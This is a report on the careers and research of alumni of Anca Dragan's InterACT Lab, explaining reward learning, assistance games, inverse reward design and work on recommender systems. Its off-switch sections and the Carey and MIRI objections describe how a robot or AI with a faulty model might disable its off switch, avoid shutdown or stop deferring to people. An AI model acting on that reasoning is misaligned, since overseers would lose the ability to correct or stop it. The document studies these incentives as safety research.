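# Alumni of Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab and where they went

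## The lab, its former members and where they are now

The InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how robots and other AI agents can work out what people want and act well around them. Anca Dragan founded it after joining the Berkeley faculty in 2015. Its former students, postdocs and visitors now include professors at Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. Others work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and METR, which evaluates large language models.

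The lab began in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of robots that work with, near or for people. According to the abstract of an early National Science Foundation grant (Grantome, *IIS 1652083*), engineers had been designing robots' interaction strategies by hand, and Dragan wanted algorithms that would generate them from a model of how people behave and how a robot's actions change what people do and what they think of the robot. Self-driving cars were the pressing application. In *Anca Dragan*, a short profile for a list of innovators under 35, Sklar (2017) reported Dragan's view that many conflicts between people and robots arise because neither side's intentions are clear to the other.

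The lab's research later broadened. *Anca Dragan*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists AI alignment among the lab's core problems. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want, and the profile applies it to robots, cars, language models and recommendation systems.

The lab overlaps with two larger Berkeley organizations. Dragan helped found Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the umbrella for the university's AI groups, and, according to Edge's *Anca Dragan*, sits on its steering committee. She is also a principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads. Several doctoral students belonged to all three at once.

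Dragan now directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, on leave from Berkeley. The safety research organisation FAR.AI lists both her DeepMind and Berkeley titles on its undated page *Anca Dragan*. *What to optimize for*, the abstract of her July 2025 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, describes current work on Google's Gemini model. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses from June 2026, names her as co-adviser of Jessy Lin, one of that year's graduates.

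In the ICML abstract, Dragan also connects the jobs by saying that robot arms, Waymo's self-driving cars and Gemini all involve optimising some measure. She cared more about what the measure should be, a question she thought "deeper and harder" than how to optimise it. In *Anca Dragan*, an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon. She was still concerned about safety because she thought designers had no good way to prevent harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic even with capable but narrow systems.

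### Human behaviour as evidence

Most of the lab's work is based on the idea that what a person does is evidence about what that person wants. Researchers formalize this by supposing that the person has a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how good it is. A robot that had this function could plan by searching for the behaviour with the highest number, but the robot does not have it, and the person usually cannot write it down. For example, most drivers have some sense of how much speed they would give up for a wider gap to the next car, but few could give an exact figure.

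Reward learning means trying to infer the reward function from what people do, choose, correct or say, instead of writing it by hand. The evidence might be a demonstration of the task, a push on the robot's arm when it moves badly, or an answer to a question. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) asked people which of two driving manoeuvres they preferred, because people struggle to demonstrate what they want with many systems.

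If people always picked the best option, the inference would be easy but brittle, since a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. The noisily rational human model allows for slips. It assumes that a person picks better options more often, but not always. For two options A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

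The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they are equally likely to choose either one, and as β grows they come close to always choosing the better one. Only the difference in reward matters, because the formula can be rewritten as 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))). With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. Researchers also call this the Boltzmann-rational model.

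Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup of coffee around a laptop (A) or over it (B), and A is better by 1. The person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 52% of the time at β = 0.1, which is barely better than chance.

The robot starts with even odds on whether A is better by 1 or B is better by 1. When the person chooses A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(β). At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, and the robot becomes 73% confident that A is better. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and the robot's confidence reaches only 52%. The same choice carries much less information in the second case. Ten choices of A in a row from the less reliable person would give the robot as much information as one from the more reliable person.

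The robot therefore needs a sensible value of β, and a wrong one can do damage. Suppose it assumes β = 1 when the person's true β is 0.1. After the person chooses A three times in a row, the robot will be about 95% sure that A is better, when the evidence justifies about 57%. This is a mild case of misspecification, in which the true reward function or the true human behaviour lies outside what the agent's model allows for. The robot also can't infer β from the choices alone, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions the same. The scale of the rewards has to come from somewhere else.

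A deeper objection to the noisily rational model is that human error is often not random. People have habits and biases that lead them to make some mistakes consistently, and the model can represent a consistent mistake only as a preference. Dragan listed human bias among the things preference learning must account for, and several former members of the lab have since worked on the problem.

The same formula underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of answers from a language model, fit a reward function to those people's choices and train the model to maximize that reward. This is one reason people who started with robot arms and simulated cars could move to language models without changing their research question.

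### Who counts as a former member

In this report, alumni are people who did research in the lab and moved on. Their ties to the lab vary a good deal, so calling them "Dragan's students" would be wrong or only partly right for many of them.

Theses are the best evidence of whom Dragan advised, because a Berkeley thesis names the professors who chaired the student's committee, and they are normally the advisers. Andreea Bobu's *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023) lists Dragan as the only chair. Three other theses list her with a second chair from another specialism. Bajcsy's *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) lists the control theorist Claire Tomlin. Milli's *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022) lists Moritz Hardt, who studies machine learning and its effects on society, and Russell and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were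 also on the committee. Reddy's *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022) lists Sergey Levine, a specialist in robot learning.

Dorsa Sadigh was never formally Dragan's student, but Dragan had a large influence on her. Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry chaired the committee for Sadigh's 2017 thesis, and Dragan was an ordinary member. Sadigh had spent the first three years of her PhD on whether one can prove that an autonomous car is safe, and had come to think that the hard part was how people and the car affect each other. In *Dorsa Sadigh*, a first-person profile for Stanford's engineering school, she recalls meeting Dragan as the degree was "nearing completion". In the thesis acknowledgements, she describes much of the recent work as a close collaboration with Dragan, and the first of the thesis's two parts is about modelling human drivers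 as approximate reward maximisers. Sadigh also credits Dragan, the first woman among her advisers and mentors, with making an academic career seem possible.

Jaime Fernández Fisac is a similar case, though the record is thinner. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, the fullest list of the people around Dragan and Russell, describes him as working under the guidance of Dragan and Griffiths on one project, about robots that expect people to teach them. This does not establish that Dragan supervised his PhD, and he names no adviser in *Jaime Fernández Fisac*. Sadigh's acknowledgements list him among the colleagues in her research groups, which suggests he was based on the control and verification side of the department. The safest description of him is therefore "collaborator".

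Dragan advised Dylan Hadfield-Menell jointly with Russell and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Together they developed the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. They followed it with the off-switch game, which models when a robot would let a person turn it off. Rohin Shah began a PhD in program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in the fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI does not name an adviser in Shah's entry.

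Sadigh started her PhD in 2012, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac in 2013, and Shah in 2014, all before Dragan had a lab at Berkeley, so she cannot have recruited any of them as new doctoral students. They were already working on something else or with someone else, and moved towards her research questions. Later students, such as Milli and Bobu, began their PhDs in 2017, when the lab was already running.

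Two members came from other universities. Dylan Losey visited the lab while he was a doctoral student at Rice University, and later did a postdoc at Stanford in the group of Sadigh, an alumna of the lab. Erdem Bıyık did his PhD at Stanford under Sadigh, then spent 2022–2023 at Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan.

Two more left the lab without a confirmed PhD. Micah Carroll is on leave from the PhD and now works at OpenAI. Lawrence Chan, whose advisers were Dragan and Russell, has worked since January 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals. His CHAI entry is listed under "Alumni" but says he is still "pursuing a PhD", so it is unclear whether he finished.

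CHAI's alumni list is a poor substitute for a list of the lab's alumni. It includes students of Russell's with no evident tie to Dragan, such as Sam Toyer, and omits Bobu, Bajcsy and Reddy. Parts of it are also years old. Hadfield-Menell's July 2021 start at MIT is still listed as upcoming, and Sadigh appears as an assistant professor, although Stanford's *Dorsa Sadigh* lists her as an associate professor. The table therefore dates the evidence for each person's current post.

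For the rest, people's own pages and their employers' pages are better sources. Bobu's page, *Andreea Bobu*, gives the MIT post, and Princeton Engineering's *Jaime Fernández Fisac* confirms Fisac's rank. His speaker biography in *Games and Filters* dates his time at Waymo. Shah's current title comes from a FAR.AI page, *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*.

| Name | Tie to the lab | Other advisers or mentors | Years of PhD or stay | First post afterwards | Present post | Evidence for present post |
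|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Collaborator; Dragan on thesis committee | Seshia, Sastry | 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford | Associate professor, Stanford; on partial leave until May 2027 | Stanford, 2025–26 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Co-advisee | Abbeel, Russell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT | Assistant professor, MIT | CHAI, undated |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Collaborator | Griffiths on joint work; main advisers unconfirmed | 2013–2018 | Research scientist, Waymo, 2019–2020 | Assistant professor, Princeton; co-founder of Vault Robotics | Fernández Fisac, about 2025–26 |
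| Rohin Shah | CHAI student from fourth year of PhD | Unconfirmed | 2014–2020 | Research scientist, DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment team lead, Google DeepMind | *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, undated |
| Smitha Milli | Co-advisee | Hardt | 2017–2022 | Postdoc | Research scientist, Meta FAIR, New York | CHAI, undated |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Co-advisee | Tomlin | PhD 2022 | Unconfirmed | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Biography, undated |
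| Siddharth Reddy | Co-advisee | Levine | PhD 2022 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Andreea Bobu | Advisee | None | 2017–2023 | Research scientist, Boston Dynamics AI Institute | Assistant professor, MIT | Bobu, 2024 or later |
| Micah Carroll | PhD student, on leave | Unconfirmed | Degree unfinished | OpenAI | OpenAI | Undated |
| Lawrence Chan | Co-advisee | Russell | Completion unclear | Redwood Research | Technical staff, METR | CHAI, undated |
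| Dylan Losey | Visiting doctoral student from Rice | Unconfirmed | Visit during PhD | Postdoc, Stanford | Faculty, Virginia Tech | Undated |
| Erdem Bıyık | Postdoc | Russell | 2022–2023 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | CHAI, undated |

The table could also include Jessy Lin, who finished in 2026 with a thesis on collaborative language agents. Dragan and the language researcher Daniel Klein advised her, so she belongs among the alumni regardless of her next post. Steven Wang and Vael Gates are harder to classify. As an undergraduate, Wang worked with Dragan and Fisac on predicting human behaviour while accounting for how far the model can be trusted, and he was then an engineer at CHAI. Gates, now at FAR.AI, worked with Dragan and others on combining the preferences of several people, but was Griffiths's student.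 A count broad enough to include them both would also include much of CHAI.

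## Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Smitha Milli at Meta

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli began with the simplest case of value alignment, one robot serving one person, and now study AI systems that serve many people. Hadfield-Menell's first papers in the area described the problem as a game and showed when a robot would let a person switch it off. In 2017 he and Milli cowrote two papers, one on how a robot should interpret a badly written reward function and the other on how it should respond to a mistaken order.

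### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means learning a reward from observed behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two problems with using IRL for value alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for that person to have coffee. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if they were alone, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible will never show the robot where the spare coffee is.

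The assistance game addresses both problems. It has two players, a person and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value of θ is. Both try to maximize the total reward over time.

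The person gains by teaching the robot θ, because the robot can then earn more for both of them. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a preference for staples, which could be strong, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

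Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone. The robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. No real people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching would help this kind of robot, but not whether people teach this way.

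The best joint strategy is also hard to use in practice. It assumes the two players can agree on a plan in advance. Finding it also takes a lot of computation, though Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later reduced the amount by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

### When a robot would let a person switch it off

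A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this incentive.

In their game, the robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action is good. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by telling the person what it plans to do and waiting for them to either allow the action or switch it off.

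Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore defers, even though it rates the action as probably good.

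Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4, and above that the robot does better by acting at once. The threshold equals the robot's own probability of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure would ignore anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

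The paper itself uses the noisily rational human model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. It also assumes that the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions depend strongly on whether the action is good. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those decisions were random. If something like lightning triggered the off switch, only the second term would remain, and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

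Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A robot would be much less useful if designers tried to make it safe by making it extremely unsure about everything. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

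Two later papers changed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the person and the robot private information. The robot may then avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, because a rational person who lacks an important fact can still make the wrong decision.

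### Badly written rewards and mistaken orders

In the off-switch game, the robot learns from what the person does with the switch. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues applied the same idea to the reward function an engineer writes for a robot. Normally the robot treats that function as the definition of its goal. They proposed that it instead treat the function as evidence of what the engineer meant, given the situations the engineer had in mind.

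Their example is a robot that has to reach a target. The engineer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the function doesn't penalize. If it takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

A robot using inverse reward design asks which true reward functions could have led the engineer to write this one. It assumes that

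P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward that the robot would earn, on average, by following the written function in the training environment. This is the noisily rational model again, with the engineer choosing between reward functions instead of actions. There was no lava in training, so a true reward function that penalizes lava fits the evidence as well as one that doesn't. The robot concludes that it does not know how bad lava is. It then plans cautiously, choosing a route that does well even under the worst of the reward functions it still considers plausible.

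The researchers tested this in simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the one that took its reward literally. It also did better in a version where the lava looked like the target to one of its two sensors. It kept this advantage when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of the terrain. But the task became much harder when the engineer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target.

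These are small tests, and no real engineers wrote the reward functions. The authors also acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and they expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions. More seriously, the method works only if the robot's set of possible reward functions includes something close to the true one.

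In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses past orders to estimate what the person wants, then does what seems best given that estimate. If its model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The robot's long-run advantage over an obedient one is larger with people who make more mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from them.

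The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues varied which features the robots considered, meaning the aspects of an outcome that a person might care about. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than a fully obedient robot. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than if they had always followed orders.

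For example, a cleaning robot's model might include speed and energy use but not noise. If its owner tells it to use the slow setting at night, nothing in the model can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and cleans at full speed.

The authors suggested a way to detect this. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a person's first order. A robot using maximum likelihood estimation should almost always follow the first order if its model is adequate. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulation, this helped robots whose models had missing features and did no harm to the others. Another advantage of maximum likelihood was that a wrong value of β didn't change the robot's actions.

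### The objection from a wrong model

In all of these results, the robot has a reason to listen because people know something it doesn't. Critics replied that an off switch matters most when the robot's model is faulty, and that a faulty model can remove that reason.

Carey (2017) gave a numerical example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it is slightly good if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says.

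The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, so the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative however well the person plays. Adding a shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty robot is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula that contains the error.

Carey then considered a robot with a built-in rule that it must shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, shut it down, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the rule applies if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails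 if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

Milli's trial period does not fully solve the problem either. Carey imagined a robot that can't tell two actions apart and always carries out the worse one. It would pass the trial because its predictions of the person's orders would look perfect. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system was wrong. He thought such a system could probably be described within an assistance game.

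A correctly programmed robot can briefly have a similar problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building example in which a robot using standard inference starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, and nothing the person does can stop it from finishing the wrong structure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, raised a more general objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander explained it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published an exchange between Stuart Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to MIRI, the off-switch game leaves out the AI's option to prevent people from switching it off, study them until it has nothing more to learn, and then act on its final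 estimate of what they want. The AI would estimate that this is better than shutting down, but nobody could correct it if its final estimate of what people want were wrong.

Russell replied that an AI becomes certain of a badly wrong goal only if its designers initially gave the right goal zero probability. If they allowed for a broader range of goals, it would stay cautious and ask permission. If it wasn't sure people would agree to let it keep observing, it would have reason to ask about that too. If the AI's final goal gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without it.

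Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to be certain. It will stop learning when more information is no longer worth gathering, and it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write to end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but people still couldn't switch it off if they had made a mistake.

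Alexander thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct. The earlier arithmetic supports this. As the robot's confidence approaches 100%, the error rate it will tolerate in a person approaches zero, so both sides should expect deference to fade as the AI learns. Russell's case depends on the AI being nearly right by then. *The Off-Switch Game* had already acknowledged part of the problem, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

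Some of Hadfield-Menell's later work also suggests that a small error in an AI's goal can do serious harm. Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), a podcast page from when he was about to start at MIT, highlights *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, his paper with Simon Zhuang. They modelled an AI whose stated goal includes only some of the things a person values, in a world with limited resources. Under certain conditions, the AI keeps taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out, and the person's overall welfare falls without limit. Letting the person revise the goal along the way can help, which is a reason to keep the AI correctable.

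### Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT, though the Center for Human-Compatible AI's list still shows his earlier rank. He runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which studies how people and AI systems affect each other, including through incentives, recommendations and policy. The group also studies the internal workings of AI models and how to learn reliably from human feedback.

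Stephen Casper is the best documented of Hadfield-Menell's students. In late 2025 he was in the final year of his PhD, working on technical safeguards and AI governance, and he had earlier spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the UK AI Security Institute. The 2025 papers in the Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* list show how far the group has moved from robots. Casper and Hadfield-Menell worked with others on the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and on how companies' choices affect the abuse of video deepfakes.

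*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025), by Ma, Qu, Bobu and Hadfield-Menell, returns to the assistance game but drops the assumption that the designer can list every possible goal in advance. Their method uses a language model to propose goals in ordinary language during a conversation. It then simulates how people with each goal would talk and uses the comparison to judge which goals are likely. They tested it with artificial users on grocery shopping and a simulated household robot. Both human and AI judges preferred it to a system that did not keep track of goals. A robot using this method can add a goal its designers forgot, which the robots in the 2017 papers could not do. But it still depends on the language model to propose the right goal and simulate people accurately, so Carey's objection applies to the language model instead.

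Another 2025 paper, *Randomness, Not Representation* by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, examines the common practice of giving language models survey questions to find out which culture's values they share. Khan and colleagues found that the answers changed with the format of the questions, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. Models also answered erratically when told to respond as a member of a particular culture. The results of such surveys may therefore depend more on the test's design than on the model's values.

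### Milli on ranking and disagreement

Milli moved from robots to social media, where the idea that behaviour reveals preferences was already very influential. A platform that ranks posts by engagement treats clicks, replies and shares as signs of what people want. If people click on things they would rather not see, the platform will infer the wrong preferences.

Milli, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected tweets from each person's personalized timeline, along with the tweets that person would have seen in chronological order. The users then answered questions about both sets, so the researchers didn't have to guess their preferences from clicks.

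Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. The study compared what people saw at one time, so it can't establish how months of such content would affect them.

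The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers by showing people more tweets from their own side. Someone still has to decide how much each of these effects matters.

At FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, Milli has worked on how language models can serve people who disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues presented a large dataset called Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They first surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from five countries, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

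This matters for RLHF because when a person compares two answers that reflect the same values, the choice reveals almost nothing about whether the person holds different ones. In the noisily rational model, the two rewards are nearly equal, so the person chooses almost at random. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps little.

The researchers solved this by prompting the model for answers that deliberately differ from one another, which made training methods much better at learning the preferences of different groups. They used this approach to collect nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries, in several languages and over conversations with more than one turn, and released the data for other researchers. A developer can use it to train one model for everyone or separate models for different groups, but it can't be used to determine which of those a divided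 public should get.

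## The robotics professors: Sadigh, Fisac, Bajcsy, Bobu and Losey

Dorsa Sadigh, Jaime Fernández Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy, Andreea Bobu and Dylan Losey kept working on robots and now teach at five different universities. Between 2016 and 2018 they wrote papers with Dragan, and often with each other, on how robots can learn from people and predict human behavior. The papers model people as noisily rational or something close to it, and much of the later work examines what happens when that model is wrong.

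### Cars that influence other drivers

Autonomous cars have usually predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way. Such a car can wait a long time to merge because it doesn't account for the possibility that another driver might make room. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave the car a model of how drivers would respond to it.

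The car first learns a typical driver's reward function from people's driving in a simulator. For each plan u it could follow, it then computes the driver's best response, h(u), and chooses the plan that maximizes its own reward, R_car(u, h(u)). *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, calls this a leader–follower game, with the car as the leader.

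To search through plans quickly, the car needs to know how a small change in its plan would change the driver's response. The slope of the driver's reward is zero at the driver's best response, and differentiating that condition gives

dh/du = −(∂²R_driver/∂h²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_driver/∂h∂u

For example, suppose a driver wants to go 30 metres per second and cares equally about matching the speed u of the car in front. The driver's reward for going at speed h is −(h − 30)² − (h − u)². Its second derivative with respect to h is −4 and its mixed derivative with respect to h and u is 2, so dh/du is 0.5. If the car in front slows down by 2 metres per second, the driver slows down by 1.

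In a full game, the driver would also try to influence the car. Sadigh left this out because the calculation would take too long and because people don't solve games when they drive. She instead assumed that drivers can tell what the car is about to do and only react to it.

Ten people with at least two years of driving experience tested the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers rewarded the car for making people slow down, change lanes or go first at an intersection, but didn't specify how. It slowed people down by merging in front of them, got them to change lanes by blocking two lanes, and got them to go first by backing up slightly. All three effects were statistically significant, although people did not react exactly as the model predicted.

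In a second study, with eight people, the car had to work out whether a driver was paying attention. Its reward included a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, so it would edge into the driver's lane to see how they reacted. Participants sometimes watched the road and sometimes played a game on a phone. The car identified distracted drivers more accurately when it probed them than when it only observed them, and it backed off when they didn't react. But probing a distracted driver is risky, and Sadigh reported that the car's ordinary reward function, which traded safety against progress, sometimes let it get dangerously close to the other car or even hit it.

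Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues combined the two methods in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018). They found that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

Drivers may not keep responding this way, however. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports a test with 12 people at Virginia Tech, where Losey works, and a separate group online. The Virginia Tech participants first practised without autonomous cars until they were expert at the simulator, so that later changes would not just reflect better driving. Cars using an existing game-theoretic method influenced people at first, but the effect faded over repeated encounters. The online participants learned to ignore the cars, and those at Virginia Tech learned to anticipate and avoid them. The 2016 findings may therefore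 apply mainly to people who have rarely encountered such cars.

Sadigh's thesis also looked at how wrong the driver model could be before the car became unsafe. Suppose the learned reward is off by at most δ for any action. The model's score could then be δ too high for the action it ranks best and δ too low for another, so a real driver might choose any action scored within 2δ of the best. Engineers can search those actions for the one that is worst for the car, which can reveal a possible collision before anyone drives it, but only if δ is a realistic bound on the error.

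### Choosing which question to ask

People often can't demonstrate how they want a car to drive, because they can only show how they themselves drive. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead has the robot show a person two trajectories, or paths over time, and ask which is better.

The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. The program starts with a wide range of possible weights and, after each answer, lowers the probability of those that would have made the answer unlikely. It also designs each question, looking for a pair of trajectories that splits the remaining hypotheses about the weights as evenly as possible, so that either answer will make many of them less likely.

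The researchers first tested this on a simulated person whose weights they knew. The program learned those weights more accurately than two other versions, one that didn't choose its questions for their usefulness and one that picked them from a ready-made set.

They then asked real people ten questions each and had them rate the resulting driving on a seven-point scale. People preferred it to driving based on altered weights. But the method learned very similar weights for most of them, so the study did not show that it could capture individual tastes. Sadigh blamed the limited features and simulator. Another possible reason is that the program started from a reference set of weights and had only ten answers to adjust them.

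In principle, looking for an even split could lead to a choice between two identical trajectories. People would choose each one half the time, but their answers would reveal nothing. The simplified formula in Sadigh's program avoids exact copies, but it doesn't directly measure how hard a question is for a person to answer.

A Stanford team that included Landolfi, Losey and Sadigh addressed this by choosing questions based on how much information the answers would give the robot. They measured this as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew what the person wanted. Asking someone to choose between two identical trajectories scores zero, because the answer is uncertain by 1 bit in both cases. A question scores close to 1 bit if it divides the robot's hypotheses evenly and would be easy to answer under any of them. In simulations and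 a user study, the method produced questions that were easy to answer.

### Learning from a push

Losey visited Dragan's lab from May to August 2017. He had already worked on how a robot arm should respond when someone pushes it. In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), a push changes the arm's future path as well as its current position.

At Berkeley, he, Bajcsy and colleagues used this idea to learn what the person wanted. Robots had usually treated a push as a disturbance. The arm would give way and then return to its original path, so the person had to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), the robot instead treats the push as evidence that its reward function is wrong.

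The robot first works out the path the person seems to want by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths and updates its reward weights θ:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one correction. The robot then plans the rest of the task with the new weights.

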